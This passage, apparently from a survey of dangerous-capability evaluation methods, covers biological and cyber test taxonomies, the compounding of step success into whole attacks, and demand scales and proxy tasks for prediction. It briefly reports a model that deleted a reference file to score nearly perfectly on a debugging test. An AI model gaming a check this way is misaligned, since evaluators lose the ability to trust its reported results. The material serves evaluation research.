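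Comparisons involving the smallest categories are weak. The percentages for "attack enhancement" are consistent with a total of only 18 answers, so a single answer would change the result by nearly six percentage points. A hierarchy lets evaluators report scores for narrow categories, but they still need enough prompts in each one.

### A taxonomy for sorting biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, published a simpler scheme in December 2024. It sorts existing biological evaluations and doesn't generate new ones. It groups evaluations by method (benchmarks, red teaming and controlled studies with people) and by subject (scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge and automation). It divides hazardous knowledge into six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify.

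The two schemes divide an attack differently. Ackerman and colleagues make operational security a separate category with 13 tasks. The Forum has no such step and includes hiding purchases under acquisition. A model that was mainly useful for avoiding discovery would stand out under the first scheme, but its results would be spread over several steps or missing under the second.

The Forum planned to map threats onto its taxonomy to find gaps in testing. Its list of 18 public sources wouldn't be enough for that, because the list gives each evaluation's method but not its subject or the step of an attack it tested. A reader therefore can't tell which steps had no tests.

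### Routes that nobody listed

Like the road ontologies, these schemes can miss anything nobody has listed. ATT&CK records methods that attackers have used, and Google DeepMind's attack types came from past incidents, so an AI system might find a route that neither includes. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that, as far as they know, nobody who develops biological benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack. They also asked their experts to focus on tasks that would change little for at least five years. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it may exclude new routes that AI makes possible.

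Models can also pass the tests themselves in unexpected ways. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that compared a model's output with a file. The model deleted the file, produced empty output and received a nearly perfect score. A label such as "debugging", though accurate for the task, would have misdescribed what the model did.

One remedy is to specify the goal and leave the route open. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives an agent an objective and a real system with its ordinary defences and settings. Every run starts from the same configuration, so evaluators can repeat runs and compare models, but the agent doesn't have to follow a planted or documented path. Evaluators could then label the agent's steps and consider new categories for any that don't fit the scheme. This works best in cybersecurity, where evaluators can run a whole attack in isolation. In biology they can't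 safely let a model attempt the final goal, so they have to rely more on experts to imagine new routes.

### From separate steps to a whole attack

A model might do well on every step and still fail to combine them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for biological agents, recommends tasks that match the steps of a route to harm, so that evaluators can use them together to estimate success on the whole route. That estimate needs further assumptions. Suppose an attack has seven steps and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time when tested separately:

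| Assumption about the whole attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 30% |
| Failures are independent | 48% |
| Failures always coincide | 90% |
| Failures are independent, with three attempts at each step | 99% |

The same step scores are compatible with all four answers. Even this range holds only if a step is no harder during a real attack than in its own test. In practice, an agent may have to begin with incomplete information from the step before, or an early mistake may alert the defenders. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that tests of isolated tasks miss this uncertainty and how steps depend on each other.

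Recent evidence gives little reason to assume that models will fail at whole attacks. In Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), the best models working without step-by-step guidance could complete only tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has built a working browser attack, and Claude models have broken into real systems during tests. Evaluators can't tell from these cases how well scores on separate steps predict success on a whole attack. They would have to test the same model on both and compare the results over many scenarios.

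Tests of separate steps remain useful when the concern is a person who uses a model for help, because that person can connect the steps and may need the model for only one. Gekker and colleagues therefore match the scoring to the threat, using complete success for an autonomous agent and success on separate steps for a model that helps a human attacker. They usually recommend including both narrow and complete tasks. If an agent gets stuck on the third of seven steps, separate tests can still measure its ability on the last four, which the complete test cannot.

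In biology, evaluators have to judge danger mainly from the steps, and averages can hide important changes. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. Suppose every model solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, and a new model solves 15 of the remaining 20 where the old one solved five. The total rises from 85% to 95%, while success on the hard tasks triples. A higher score still doesn't translate directly into a probability of harm. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that it "remains unclear" what the improving results mean for the risk to society, then gives its own estimates of that risk.

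### What publishing a scheme gives away

ATT&CK's categories give attackers little help because they describe methods already in use, but working challenges are more sensitive. Anurin and colleagues published 11 of their 15 challenges and withheld the four hardest, which can also serve as fresh tests if future models train on the public ones. According to the labels in their table, each of the four is the only challenge for its tactic, so the public set covers nine tactics instead of 13. Google DeepMind's 50 challenges are all private.

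Ackerman and colleagues published their categories and elements, which they consider no more revealing than the existing literature. They restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint. They withheld the name of the model in the pilot, and they supply the prompts without answers. Omitting the answers reduces the danger of a leak and keeps models from learning them, but experts then have to grade every response.

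Any biosecurity researcher can criticise the 27 elements, but only vetted users can check whether the full list is missing an important task. A second group of vetted experts could write its own list before seeing the original, then publish only the number of tasks that appear on both lists.

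## Describing tasks by measured demands instead of categories

Categories sort tasks by kind, not difficulty, so scores in suites such as CritBench are hard to compare across categories. The main alternative is to rate every task on common scales for what it demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and then place models on the same scales.

### Eighteen scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed 18 such scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the final version (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) on 1 April 2026. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension and reasoning about other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and how long a competent person would need to answer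 it. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

Ratings run from 0 to 5, and 5 includes anything harder. Each scale's rubric describes every level and gives three example questions per level. On the spatial reasoning scale, copying text between documents is level 0, predicting where a ball thrown in a mild wind will land is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. The knowledge scales roughly follow schooling, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

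The levels are also supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. About one person in 100 should be able to answer a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. Zhou and colleagues haven't calibrated this rule of thumb. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to anchor the levels in data from people, but *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis that uses some of the same data, considers the extrapolation to the world's population too fragile for now.

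GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, with three people on each. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have:

*r* = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random ratings)

Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83. They then settled their differences by discussion or majority vote, and GPT-4o's agreement with the result averaged 0.86. Researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good, but the index is lenient. On a six-level scale, two raters who differ by one level on every item still score 0.83. The raters also belonged to the team that wrote the rubrics, and sometimes they couldn't explain their ratings afterwards, so outsiders might agree less.

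The ratings also depend on which AI model produces them. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83), but a small Llama model reached only 0.74. Laboratories that want comparable ratings should therefore use the same rater.

### Predicting success

A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has a level of 4.3 for natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the level at 4.3. The method makes results more comparable mainly because levels, unlike percentages, are largely unaffected by the mix of questions.

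The following example uses made-up numbers. Suppose the agent that has to free disk space faces these demands, and that its chance of meeting each one is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 × (level − demand))):

| Scale | Task's demand | Model's level | Chance of meeting the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3 | 5 | 98% |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 4.5 | 73% |
| Formal sciences, including computing | 2 | 5 | 99.8% |

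If the three chances are independent, the agent finds 50 gigabytes that are safe to delete in about 72% of runs (0.98 × 0.73 × 0.998). It is most likely to fail at working out which files matter. If the operator labelled the backup folder clearly enough to reduce the second demand to 2, the predicted chance would rise to about 97%.

Zhou and colleagues made their own predictions with random forests, programs that combine many decision trees, rather than a fixed formula like this one. They trained one for each of 15 language models to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of a correct answer than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5.

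Predictions from the ratings scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones. A simpler method based on averaged word representations scored 0.74 on new tasks. Both methods' scores fell much further on new benchmarks. A benchmark's average accuracy doesn't help, because it gives every question the same prediction.

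Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting correct answers from two taxonomies, one based on domains and the other on levels of learning, and report that their scales did better. Neither taxonomy classified hazards, so this doesn't show that scales are better for finding dangers.

The ratings also showed that benchmarks often don't test what their names suggest, so a category label such as "reasoning" or "medical calculation" can hide what a benchmark demands. One model scored 90.5% on one mathematical reasoning benchmark and 13.3% on another that demands much more reasoning. The questions in MedCalcBench, which is supposed to test medical calculation, differ mainly in how much attention they require.

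### How far the predictions reach

These results come from text questions with clear answers. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that needed long answers or had several valid ones. They also dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders didn't clearly agree on how to grade GPT-4o's answers. Many dangerous capability evaluations involve hours of open-ended work with tools, which the study didn't cover.

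*Tracking AI progress* covers 21 models and finds that the leading ones now exceed level 5 on every dimension. No question is rated above 5, so these models' levels are extrapolations. On the scale for time, level 5 starts at about 16 hours of a competent person's work, so it can't distinguish a two-day hacking task from a two-month one. *Tracking AI progress* uses scores from the original team, so it extends their work but doesn't independently replicate it. *Scales++* (2025) also reuses 16 of the scales, to pick small subsets of benchmarks.

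*Tracking AI progress* also points out a flaw in how the method assigns levels. Suppose a question demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, and a model's levels are 6 and 1 respectively. The model will probably fail because it is weak in natural science, but the method counts the failure against its formal science because the question demanded a higher level there.

Small errors in prediction can matter a lot when someone can keep trying. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average. If a model has a predicted 1% chance of completing an attack but the true figure is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 92%, rather than the predicted 39%. A developer could use the scales to choose which tests to run first, but not to skip a test.

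### The same demands with a different hazard

Suppose two tasks both require a model to find the same flaw in a program, one so that the maintainers can repair it and the other to break in. The tasks could have identical ratings on all 18 scales, and then only a description of the hazard would distinguish them.

The scales don't describe permissions either. If the operator write-protects the backup folder, finding the right files is as demanding as before. Carro and colleagues' common headings and the six-axis scheme for agent benchmarks both cover the agent's tools, but a demand profile doesn't.

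The scales don't measure hazards, but this helps when choosing proxy tasks. The repair task is harmless and makes the same demands as the break-in, so it is a plausible stand-in. A tester could search thousands of rated questions for harmless ones whose demands match those of a dangerous task.

### Task vectors and proxy tasks

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes a more direct way to check whether a proxy task resembles its target. Its focus is uplift, which is people's performance on a harmful task with an AI model divided by their performance without one. Published ratios for biological planning and research tasks range from 0.94 to 2.5, but the studies used different tasks and scoring, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

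Their proposal describes each task *t* with a vector **v** of 18 numbers, which are unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales:

- Four describe the thinking involved, such as complexity and expertise.
- Six describe knowledge, such as programming and biology.
- Four describe resources, such as tools and coordination.
- Four describe risk, such as how detectable and how reversible the outcome is.

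Given a set of weights **w**, the similarity of two tasks is

*S*(*tᵢ*, *tⱼ*) = **w**ᵀ(**v**ᵢ ⊙ **v**ⱼ) ÷ (‖**w**ᵀ**v**ᵢ‖ × ‖**w**ᵀ**v**ⱼ‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two tasks' numbers on each dimension, weights the results and adds them up. The bottom multiplies the two tasks' weighted totals. A logistic formula then converts *S* into the probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁*S*))

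In a hypothetical example, Vaccaro and colleagues compare a harmless biological planning task with a dangerous one and get a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance that the harmless task is a valid proxy. They present the scheme as an illustration and leave its dimensions, weights and implementation to be validated later with data and experts.

The formula needs to be fixed before anyone tries that. Doubling every weight halves *S*, so the score depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. In the paper's own example, giving every dimension a weight of 1 gives a similarity of 0.06, while equal weights that add up to 1 give 1.08. Ordinary cosine similarity, which always gives identical tasks a score of 1, would be 0.90.

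Including the risk dimensions also lowers a proxy's similarity score for being harmless, which is the reason for using a proxy. A good proxy should need the same skills as its target but be much less dangerous. In the example, the cosine similarity between proxy and target is 0.99 on the 14 dimensions for thinking, knowledge and resources, but 0.65 on the four for risk.

The 88% probability has little meaning yet, because Vaccaro and colleagues assumed β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59 for illustration. With those values, even a proxy with no similarity to its target would have a 68% chance of being valid. The paper also uses two different standards for validity. The main text suggests that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variance in results on similar tasks, which requires a correlation above 0.5. The appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

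A harder problem is that estimating β₀ and β₁ requires results on target tasks as well as proxies, and nobody can safely collect target results for a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating proxies on similar tasks first. For example, researchers could check how well performance on one harmless laboratory task predicts performance on another. This could expose bad proxies and would improve on safety cases that rest on weak proxy evidence, but the final step from harmless tasks to a dangerous one would still be an assumption.

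### Scales for propensities

Because a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. A model with propensity θ then succeeds with probability

P = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*x*))

Here *a* sets how sharply the probability of success falls at the limits of the range, and *A* makes that probability 1 in the middle. In the earlier choice between $10, $30 and $500, the acceptable range for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1.

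Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether adding propensity ratings improves predictions based on Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales. On benchmarks left out of training, adding three propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of 12 models. On benchmarks used in training, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The benchmarks were ordinary tests, such as law school admission questions, so the results don't show whether the method can predict dangerous behaviour.

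*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism. For each propensity, GPT-4o wrote questions set in ten high-risk contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity. GPT-5.1 then rated the acceptable range for each question without seeing the range GPT-4o had aimed for. Both limits of the rated range matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%. Exact agreement was below 9% for questions meant to separate a neutral system from a mildly biased one, the distinction that would matter most for an early warning.

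Romero and colleagues describe this as a check of internal consistency, because one AI model wrote the questions and another rated them with the same rubrics. They haven't yet measured any model's propensities with the battery and leave agents to future work. Their list comes from research on human psychology and has no entry for colluding with other AI systems or going beyond an authorised target.

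### Combining categories with scales

The propensity battery seems to be the closest anyone has come to combining the two approaches, because each question has both a context and a position on a scale. But a context such as cybersecurity isn't a hazard, and the battery has no rules that connect contexts to tools or permissions. Zhou and colleagues invite others to extend their method to safety, propensities and agents.

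Adding levels could improve the rules of an ontology, such as the earlier one that uses IBM's AI Atlas Nexus to find tests for each risk. Suppose risk *r* requires level *n* of capability *c*, and task *t* requires level *m*:

requires(*r*, *c*, *n*) ∧ requires(*t*, *c*, *m*) ∧ *m* ≥ *n* → relevant(*t*, *r*)

If a cyberattack requires level 5 in writing code, a level 1 programming exercise no longer counts as relevant to it.

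Levels would also make coverage more informative. Six hazards and five levels of difficulty make 30 combinations. A suite with one level 2 test for each hazard would cover 100% of the hazards but only 20% of the combinations, and a reader could see that it had no hard tests.

For agents, the ratings would have to refer to a task in a particular environment. If the server has a tool that lists every file with no second copy, finding the backups might be rated level 1 instead of level 4. A record that listed the task's demands but not the agent's tools could therefore be wrong by several levels.
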